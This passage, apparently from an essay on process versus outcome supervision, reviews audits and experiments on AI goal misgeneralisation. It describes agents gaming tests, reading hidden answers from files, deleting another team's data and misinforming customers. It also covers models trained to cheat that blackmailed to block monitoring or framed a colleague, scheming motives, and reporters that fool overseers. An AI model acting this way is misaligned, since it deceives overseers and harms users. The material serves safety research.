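An audit can also mistake a sound method for an unsound one. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) measured how five models' diagnoses changed when the models were given different combinations of facts about a case. Many of the effects that looked strange turned out to be clinically plausible, since the same finding can support one diagnosis and count against another.

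Even if an auditor judges written reasoning perfectly, that reasoning may not have produced the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested this by giving 14 models medical questions with edits that should matter to a clinician, such as reversing the severity of a symptom or removing a piece of evidence. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer did not change. Accuracy also stayed the same when they corrupted the written reasoning or did not ask for any. A clinician who approved the explanations would have learned little about how these models reached their diagnoses. Audits of written solutions can therefore miss unsound computations behind sound text, and they can also fault a model for bad text that did not affect its answer.

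### Agents that complete the task

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, leave better evidence. Their actions are part of the method, and the logs record those actions even if the accompanying text misrepresents them.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audited three models handling customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The benchmark checks mainly whether the task ended in the right state. Between 27% and 78% of the successes it reported involved a breach of procedure, such as breaking the company's rules or giving the customer false information about them. GPT-5 was both the judge of these breaches and one of the three models tested. A manual review also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory reward signals and accidental successes, so not every breach means that the model chose a bad method when an acceptable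 one was available.

Cybersecurity exercises usually ask an agent to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 such tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the string from the testing system's files.

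An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench. That rate covers failed as well as successful attempts and comes from older data on other models. NIST had people confirm every reported case but warned that its search tool could have missed others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also describes the results from its automated monitor as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then took them anyway, so ignorance of the rules can't fully explain the cheating.

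When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still obtained passes by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. Judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as cheating, and a milder warning, which reminded agents about valid methods, reduced this by only 6 points. Planted shortcuts show what agents do when they have a chance to cheat, but such chances may be rarer in ordinary work. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) designed shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This removes the need for a fallible judge but catches only cheating of the planted kind.

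Results for coding agents are similar. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before the agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated.

Models also differ in how they cheat on the same tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve other models' benchmark scores. No agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems, but most runs broke the rules on a test of using software functions. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly always did so by writing training examples to match the test questions that had been answered wrongly. Two GPT models cheated less, only four times in total, three of them by repeating the same training with different random settings and keeping the best score.

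The most recent comparison of released systems is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on December 1, 2026. Its test of cheating has 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one case described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for some of the 20 models were:

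| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Released systems therefore vary in how often they use unendorsed methods, though the table doesn't show why. The models differ in training data, rewards and starting points, and their developers may have trained some of them specifically not to cheat. Even two models from one company, such as Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, may differ in all these respects. The spread is good evidence for premise 2 but very weak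 evidence for premise 3.

The rates also combine episodes in which a permitted method could have succeeded with episodes in which none could, which must be separated for this argument. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for one model, Beam, in each environment of Gray Swan's test. In 6 of 44 episodes, Beam copied an insecure repair from an internal forum, and the repair passed the tests. A secure repair would also have passed, so a reward for passing would not have favoured either method, and Beam usually avoided the unendorsed one. In a hacking exercise that it could solve within the permitted scope, Beam stayed within that scope in all five episodes. When the exercise could only be completed by leaving the scope, Beam left it in four of five episodes. No permitted method could succeed there, so a reward for completing the exercise would have favoured the unendorsed one.

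## Tests of equally rewarded systems outside their training conditions

An audit covers only the tasks the auditors chose, and a system's aim may not affect how it performs them. Of the two delivery robots described earlier, one aims to deliver parcels and the other aims only to make its usual movements, but they behave identically until a road closes.

Ties in reward matter for safety mainly because, in situations that training missed, a capable system with the wrong aim can do more damage than an incompetent one, since it applies its skills to that aim. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited observations in one environment can fail to identify a system's aim, so researchers have to change the conditions so that the candidate aims lead to different actions.

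### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a platform video game that generates its levels at random. The player starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always stood at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

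Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system becomes incompetent in new conditions. The reward was correct, since the system earned it only by reaching the coin. But in the training levels, going to the right-hand end earned exactly as much as going to the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and gave exact rates in *CoinRun*. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where it was placed at random. But an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. A simple script that always moved right, jumping at random, collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at staying alive. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues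 found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that cannot see it, so those agents may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value reaching the wall. Both had learned from the same levels and rewards, so the researchers attribute the difference to inductive bias.

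In another experiment, a cleaner example of a tie, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a designer could have intended either. The strong preference for colour must therefore have come from the network and the training algorithm, as premise 3 predicts. The results were also consistent across different random starting weights, so training can settle a tie quite reliably and still do so in a way the designers did not intend.

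One might doubt that such a small network has an aim. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing a goal, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule linking what it sees to what it does. When they tried the test on artificial paths in a grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for one that wandered at random after a change of starting point. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. In CoinRun, "aim" is best read as a description of what the agent reliably does, and that reliable behaviour is enough to cause a problem in new levels.

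### How much variety breaks the tie

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so more often reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its last 20%. These fixes resemble adding 13/39, on which only one method of cancelling works, to the fractions on which both work. Nobody had to judge the agents' individual moves, and doing so might not have helped, since most sensible moves towards the coin were also moves to the right.

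Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without giving any rewards in the new levels. A proprietary algorithm examined images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. That choice supplies one bit of information, which was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two and included the right one. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another agent, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses without any human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

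Once some training levels separate the two aims, an agent that ignores the coin loses a little reward, so the tie is no longer exact. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that a near-tie can be just as dangerous if training stops slightly short of the best possible score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a proxy for it lead to different behaviour in 2% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that gets within 0.02 of the best score could produce it. If the goals lead to different behaviour in 90% of the levels where developers later use the system, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each of those, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

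The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it makes no assumptions about inductive bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similarly general lemma about training environments that are ambiguous between goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what training does in practice, using a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese or opens chests with keys. In two of the three environments, ordinary training continued to produce the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

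Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Training that concentrates on the levels with the highest regret will therefore focus on those cases, even if nobody has identified the proxy. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise by much on any mixture of the available levels.

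Practical versions of the method were usually more robust than ordinary training. The most advanced one worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it relied on a solver that calculated the best possible score. When the agent's own past scores replaced the solver, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. All versions also depend on trainers being able to create situations that separate two aims and reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy with cheese but much harder with a real opportunity to escape human control, which trainers can only imitate.

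### Honest solutions and suspicious reasoning

In CoinRun, the wrong aim became visible only when the levels changed. A 2025 experiment found that equally good results can lead to different behaviour even on new problems of the same kind. The researchers tried to make a language model game its tests by training it only on honest solutions.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing code that treated that input as a special case. A system prompt urged it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and 28% of its solutions included such a special case. The researchers drew ten solutions to each problem and selected honest ones. They then used another language model and manual checks to remove any remaining gamed solutions, which left 146 examples. They trained the model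 on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged gaming.

After training, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before, although every training example ended in an honest solution. Gaming fell when the researchers kept the original prompt during training. The examples also increased gaming in the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before training, did so less afterward, but still more than when they were trained with the prompt left in. Since the effect carried over to other models, it did not depend entirely on hidden quirks that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text.

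The reasoning that came with the solutions probably explains this result. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included a plan to pass them in 32% and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It considered adding a special case for the faulty test, then decided to start with the correct logic and wrote a function without the special case.

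Several readers objected that the result was unsurprising. The researchers had filtered out the gamed solutions but kept reasoning written under a prompt that encouraged gaming, so the training data still contained the tendency to game. The objection is probably right, and it supports the case for looking beyond outcomes. A check on the final code gives full marks to an honest function whether the model went straight to it or first considered cheating. The difference in reasoning did not change the reward here, but it apparently affected what the model did later.

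Training makes an output more likely given the text that precedes it, so the prompt affects what the model learns. If the prompt includes an instruction to pass the tests no matter what, the model would focus on the tests anyway. Without that instruction, the same reasoning is more focused on tests than the model's usual output, so training makes this focus a habit. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up, found that the effect depends on the direction in which the prompt changes between generation and training. Encouraging misbehaviour during generation and removing the encouragement for training strongly increased gaming, whereas an appropriate contrast between the two prompts reduced it.

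It is unclear how much a judge of steps would have helped. About two thirds of the examples stated no intention to pass the tests, and the researchers did not try training on the code alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning. One reader also pointed out that training can make a line of written reasoning more common without strengthening the internal computation that produced it. Training favours whatever change most easily makes the text more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation.

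The experiment also used fine-tuning on filtered outputs, in which a model learns to imitate selected examples, rather than reinforcement learning. Keeping only successful outputs is similar to giving them a reward of 1 and the others 0, but reinforcement learning does not normally swap the prompt between writing an output and learning from it. The researchers thought this was almost certainly not why leading models game tests. Their experiment shows that selecting outcomes perfectly can leave an unwanted tendency in place, and even strengthen it, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

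### The same cheating under two descriptions

The training prompt can also affect how far a rewarded behaviour spreads. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

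Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Such cheating is usually called reward hacking, and some models trained with a prompt that also told them that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

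Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct unrelated to the coding problems. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Averaged over these scenarios and eight ratings by an automated auditor, the models trained without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher scores mean more misconduct. The models trained with that permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

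Both groups received the same outcome reward and learned the behaviour that earned it, but they acted differently elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission is compatible with following instructions, while cheating without it strengthens a more general tendency to ignore what people want. The reward is the same for both tendencies. The prompt is part of the training input, though, so this experiment changes the training conditions as well as the resulting policy.

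In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny changed the starting model instead, first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. After the same reinforcement learning, however, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents. Some of this increase was present before reinforcement learning. In another test, they used documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. Models that later learned to cheat judged actions this way more often, whereas learning to cheat without the documents had no meaningful effect on these judgments.

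These results support premise 3, because earlier training changed what the models learned from the same reward. They also suggest that developers cannot reliably predict the change by asking a model what it approves of. But Jose and Stastny tested only one base model and one set of tasks. Another replication, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

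*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used inoculation prompts in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that they give only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found, in small-scale tests on Qwen models, that some later prompts can bring the suppressed behaviour back. A model that behaves well by default may therefore still have the tendency that its training seemed to prevent.

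### Predicting an aim from a reward

If the reward does not determine a system's aim, predicting its behaviour requires some other basis. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed a framework for this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it favours earn reward. A motive is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a particular result. Its "fitness" is how much acting on it helps the motive keep its influence once developers deploy the system.

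Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a model that rates its work. Three kinds of motive could lead it to earn the maximum:

| Motive | Why it earns the maximum | Likely behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something closely tied to it | The agent does whatever scores best | Probably continues to do whatever would earn reward |
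| Scheming | Scoring well gets the agent into use, which serves a longer-term goal | Probably tries to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | Each motive earns reward in the situations where it applies | Depends on the patchwork; may resemble behaviour in training |

According to a May 2026 clarification, all three motives would produce the same behaviour in training, assuming there is only one best way to behave. The agent's good scores there would not reveal which motive it had, but the difference could be enormous once it had real power.

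Mallen and Shlegeris compare the missing information to a Bayesian prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Suppose an intended motive is initially four times as likely as reward-seeking. If both earn the same reward, selection leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If the tests contain errors that only the reward-seeker exploits, and selection therefore favours it by a factor of eight, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking. The prediction depends on the initial odds and the strength of selection, and nobody has measured either for an advanced system.

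The considerations that might supply a prior favour different motives. A single general motive such as reward-seeking may take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork of motives, but the patchwork may be faster to use. Counting possible goals favours scheming, though one reader of the post repeated Belrose and Pope's objection to such counts. Intended motives may be favoured from the start because models imitate people and developers tell them how they should behave.

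Developers could also test for some motives directly. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept. A schemer, which mainly wants to stay in use, should refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to correct it. The offer serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. Unlike the CoinRun agent, though, a schemer has a reason to pass the test, so repeated testing might remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris add that supervising the process does not reduce a schemer's fitness.

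They acknowledge that the framework would be of little use if the order of events in training matters a lot. An agent that is penalised early for crude cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Its eventual motive would then depend on a long series of earlier updates, which a comparison of final rewards leaves out. This is the reachability part of premise 3, and the experiments on rare behaviours suggest that it can matter in practice.

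Oliver Habryka, who recommended the post to the forum's readers, criticised it for leaving out reflection. He expects that a powerful system's motives will be shaped largely by its own thinking about what it wants. The 2026 clarification accepted the point, saying that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of a system's motives. It also predicted that motives would change while systems are in use, particularly if they can share memories and keep learning. A system could then end up with aims that no reward in training had selected, and a test of its motives before release would not detect them.

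## The objection that judgments of steps are underdetermined too

Evidence that a final reward leaves the method open favours process supervision only if judging steps leaves it less open, or leaves safer things open. The parity objection denies this. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. A judge sees a step but not the computation that produced it.
2. Many policies therefore produce the same steps and earn the same step rewards.
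3. Inductive bias and reachability decide which of these policies training finds.
4. So step rewards leave the method open just as outcome rewards do, and underdetermination is no reason to prefer them.

The first three lines are as sound for steps as they are for final results. The problem is that "just as" can mean "also" or "to the same degree", and only the first, weaker reading follows from the premises.

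### Byrnes and the shell game

In an example from Byrnes, someone asks an AI system to work out how to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The system thinks and prints a first step, to list the technical approaches and the parts each one needs. It thinks again and prints a smaller step, to search the papers and patents and sort them by approach. Auditors occasionally score a printout, and training uses the scores. The scheme is attractive because the system then does what each printout describes, so the printouts seem to be a full account of its work.

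Byrnes objected that every printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody observes. Once we include that thinking, the scheme rewards a series of outcomes, and calling it process-based is "almost a shell game". Trainers can audit the printouts, but they can only hope that the printouts describe all the thinking that matters. The system might first think about how to escape, then print a message meant to win over whoever reads it.

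Byrnes nevertheless accepts Karnofsky's scheme as a remedy for one narrower problem. Suppose a system does something slightly manipulative during a task, or acquires a little influence it shouldn't have. Nobody notices, the task goes better, and training reinforces the behaviour. After many repetitions, the system may seek power boldly and skilfully. Karnofsky's scheme prevents this reinforcement because nothing that happens after a proposal affects its score. Byrnes considers whether a system might accidentally get out of its isolation and score better as a result, but thinks ordinary computer security could prevent this.

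The scheme was not meant to solve the harder problem that a system might never seek power during training, then suddenly do so when it has a real opportunity. The "finders keepers" remark applies here. One internal estimate of value might track how well a proposal would score in an audit, and another how much it would help the project. If both predict every audit score correctly, the audits can't correct whichever one the system found first. Using audit scores instead of results changes what the estimate must predict, but different estimates can still predict those scores equally well.

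### What a judge of steps can miss

The objection combines four problems. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes three lines: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408.

A judge can confirm that 17 × 20 is 340 but can't tell whether the model recalled the product or doubled 17 and added a zero. This hidden computation within a step is harmless here, but it would matter more if the step were a proposal to sign a contract and the system had thought about it for five hours.

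The written steps may also have played no part in producing the answer. The model may have computed 408 before writing them, and written them only because its trainers reward them. We could test this by changing 340 to 350 wherever it appears and letting the model finish the sum. The model would answer 418 if it relies on the written steps and 408 if it doesn't. With hidden computation, by contrast, later work may depend on a step even though nobody knows where the step came from.

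*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a more visible mismatch. In some cases, a model's reasoning indicated that it had found enough evidence to answer a question, but its response was a refusal that cited a lack of relevant information. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that supports the final decision, scored by a model that checks whether one text follows from another. This discourages contradictions, but the model being trained could still receive the full reward by deciding first and writing matching reasoning afterwards.

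Steps can also persuade the judge without being good. This is a practical problem because the judges are often trained models. According to *VeriGate* (2026), policies trained directly on such judges' scores can exploit systematic quirks in the judges without reasoning any better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that badly specified step rewards are easier to game than outcome rewards. In this respect process supervision may be worse than a reward for results, since an accurate answer key for 17 × 24 accepts only 408, however persuasive the working is.

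Finally, different aims can lead to the same judged steps. A model might write the three lines to get the right product or, like the schemers discussed earlier, to get its developers to release it.

### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem closely related to that of persuasive steps, using a thought experiment about answering questions. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that uses camera images and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

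The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two reporters would do equally well on those cases:

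- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so the data favour neither. If people make mistakes, the data favour the simulator. With 1,000 training questions and 10 wrong labels, a perfect translator matches 990 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. The difference becomes dangerous when the system finds a plan that fools people, because the translator then reports that the diamond has gone while the simulator reports that it is safe.

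An obvious response is to collect better training data. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways of doing so and found a remaining problem with each:

| Source of the training answers | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people | A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer | A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, and so spots any trick a person could devise |
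| An operator whose understanding AI assistants have extended | A reporter limited to people's original concepts | A reporter limited to what people can learn with the available computing power, which may be less than the predictor knows |
| People who adopt the most accurate model of the world that a computer search can find | A reporter limited by how fast people can learn | The new model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so people may not know how to label the cases |

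Christiano and colleagues were looking for the worst case, so the table shows that the data would allow a bad reporter, but not that training would produce one. Another approach is to keep the data and try to bias training towards the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with the video, so its answers would vary without tracking the diamond.

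A solver trained on step rewards faces a similar choice. It can write a step because the step is valid or because the judge would accept it. If the judge is always right about the steps in training, both policies can get full reward. If the judge sometimes accepts bad steps or rejects good ones, the policy that anticipates the judge can get more. This is less worrying in mathematics, where someone can often check a doubtful step another way, than in the vault, where people may have no other way to find out what happened.

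### Fewer policies remain tied

Defenders of process supervision can reply that judging steps leaves fewer policies tied. Let O be the set of policies that earn the full outcome reward, and S the set that earn every step reward. If training uses both kinds of reward and some policy earns both in full, the tied set is the overlap of O and S, which can't be larger than O. In the earlier counting example, a judge with three blind spots reduced the number of tied sequences from 512 to four. If training uses step rewards alone, the tied set is S, which can be larger than O because it can include policies that satisfy the judge but get the wrong result.

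However, a smaller tied set doesn't always mean fewer methods. Suppose a network could reach its answers by any of 10 computations and accompany each with any of 50 explanations, which makes 500 policies. If the judge accepts only five of the explanations, 50 policies remain, but they still include all 10 computations. This is what happens when the text is idle. The same is true of 10 aims if each is compatible with every acceptable explanation.

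The reply works better when the objection is about hidden computation, because some ways of thinking are likely to affect the printed step. A model that simplifies fractions by striking out digits will eventually write a false equation if it has to show its work on enough fractions. Judgments of steps still can't distinguish computations that always produce the same steps, though many of the differences between them would not matter to a designer.

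When flawed steps can persuade the judge, it matters which policies remain. Suppose that 60% of a model's right answers come with sound reasoning, 30% with visible flaws and 10% with flaws that the judge misses. Rejecting the visible flaws raises the sound share to 60/70, or about 86%. But suppose the judge also rejects five out of six sound solutions because they are terse or unfamiliar. It then accepts only 20 of every 100 solutions, 10 sound and 10 flawed, so the sound share falls from the original 60% to 50%.

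### Confining each reward to one step

Another reply accepts that the method stays open but argues that the remaining possibilities are less dangerous if no reward crosses from one step to another. Ordinary process supervision does not meet this condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the process reward as the sum of the scores for all T steps,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

A system that maximises this sum can benefit from a bad step that improves later scores. Suppose an honest first step scores 1 and the next two steps score 0.5 each, for a total of 2. A first step that subtly misleads the judge scores 0.6 but lets the next two score 1 each, for a total of 2.6. Training on the sum favours the misleading step. If each score affects only the step it belongs to, training favours the honest step, which scores 1 rather than 0.6.

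In a blog post about *MONA*, which confines rewards in this way, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah give several reasons to think that gaming a single step is usually less dangerous than gaming a sequence. A single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. A sequence can also lead to situations unlike any people have experienced, where they may be unable to tell good actions from bad.

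Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that the judge must not base approval on what happened after the action, or on step scores worked out backwards from results. A judge trained to recognise steps that tend to precede right answers would fail this condition, because its scores would indirectly reward outcomes.

When the condition holds, the reply works fairly well against hidden computation, because even a system whose thinking nobody can follow earns no extra reward from covert actions. Idle text also matters less when the judged step is an action. If the system proposes to send an email, its explanation may be false, but the auditors read the same email that the recipient will get.

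Persuasive steps remain a problem, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address gaming within a single step. In some cases, their agent wrote a function with a separate branch for every test case. Byrnes expects proposals to come with increasingly elaborate explanations, which may turn into disinformation where the auditors can't check them. But he accepts Karnofsky's argument that overselling proposals is not the kind of tendency that leads to a loss of control. The argument is plausible when a bad proposal only wastes money, but it is less reassuring if a single approved step could do great harm, so it depends on designers keeping the steps small.

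The reply is weakest when the objection concerns a system's aims. Byrnes argues that a system rewarded only for its next step will probably still develop preferences about the more distant future. Auditors favour proposals that they expect to turn out well, so forecasts of what will happen help the system predict its scores. Good forecasts will therefore tend to go with good scores, and wanting certain things to happen in the future may help the system earn those scores.

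Byrnes concedes that training would discourage the system from sacrificing its next score for a later goal. But as long as the goal and the next score favour the same actions, training strengthens the goal. They might favour different actions only in a very unfamiliar situation, such as a real opportunity to escape. A capable system could succeed there on its first attempt, before the trainers could correct it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly allow that an agent might reason about its goals and take a single step that commits its future selves to them. Rewards confined to one step would not encourage this but might not prevent it.

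### The cost in capability

Byrnes objects even more strongly to the effect of confining rewards. He compares the system to an employee who believes, whenever they write an email, that the world will end just before they press Send. The employee expects the boss to meet them at the gates of heaven and choose heaven or hell for them by judging whether the email looked like the right thing to send. When the world doesn't end, the employee is surprised but believes the same about the next email. Even a lazy human employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this system cares about consequences only to the extent that an auditor might foresee them.

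Judging a step can require a lot of context. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent idea, but auditors need to know a lot about the design to see why. They must also distinguish it from perhaps a million similar-looking proposals that would not help, because their judgment is the system's only reason to choose the useful one. In the extreme case, a good audit would require redoing much of the project.

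Gathering information raises a related problem. A system working on lidar might propose to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about the rules. The auditors can't tell whether it is unsure, so they reward requests that look as if they would clear up its confusion. Byrnes also thinks the scheme would rule out actions that work for reasons people can't understand. His example is move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. Expert commentators said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing in AlphaGo's style.

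He concluded that an advanced system trained in this way might be unable to do anything significant. Developers would then have a strong reason to use something else, which would make the safety benefit almost worthless. But the argument assumes that auditors have little context. According to Farquhar and colleagues, approval can draw on the system's own explanation, large forecasting exercises or thousands of hours of research. A reply in the comments on their post adds that the overseer can see the history of the work and, in some settings, the immediate result of an action. These aids would help with the bolt supplier, though they would make audits more expensive. They would not help much with move 37 unless the system could explain it.

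Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, and think this trade is probably worthwhile for systems far more capable than people. The size of the loss also depends on how good the judge is. In a small reproduction of one of their experiments, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports no gaming with the best learned judge, but the system behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with an ideal judge. Byrnes was thinking of systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a person does over a lifetime, and warned that his argument might not apply to language models. He thought there might be no loss, or even a gain, for the systems of 2023.

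### Shorter steps

If a long stretch of unseen thinking is the problem, designers can judge the work more often. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a scale on which a judge labels every k-th step. When k is 1, the judge labels nearly every step. When k is at least as large as the number of steps in the task, there are no step labels, only the outcome. A step on this scale is a short outcome, as the parity objection has it, but designers can adjust how short it is, and a shorter outcome leaves less room for unseen work.

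The amount of unseen computation in a step can vary enormously. A language model produces each token with one pass through its network. At 50 tokens a second, five hours of private thinking would take 900,000 passes, while a short sentence might take 30. Byrnes was open to the idea that a model can't devise and carry out a dangerous plan in a single pass, but he didn't know how much thinking would be enough. If each step allowed only a little unseen computation, he would worry much less about a sudden betrayal, but he doubted that the system could do much useful work. The system's usefulness would depend on whether a model can do its difficult thinking in writing, where a judge can read it.

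Even then, shorter steps help only if the model uses what it writes, and dividing the text into smaller pieces doesn't make the answer depend on it. Shorter steps don't reveal an aim either, because the network's weights can encode the aim and influence every pass, so the model doesn't have to work it out again each time.

Judging steps separately can make persuasive mistakes easier or harder to catch. A line of algebra is easier to check than a page, but a single action in a long project may be harder to evaluate because its purpose depends on other parts of the project. Each step of a harmful plan could also look reasonable. Farquhar and colleagues admit that taking the step people like best each time might still lead to a disaster.

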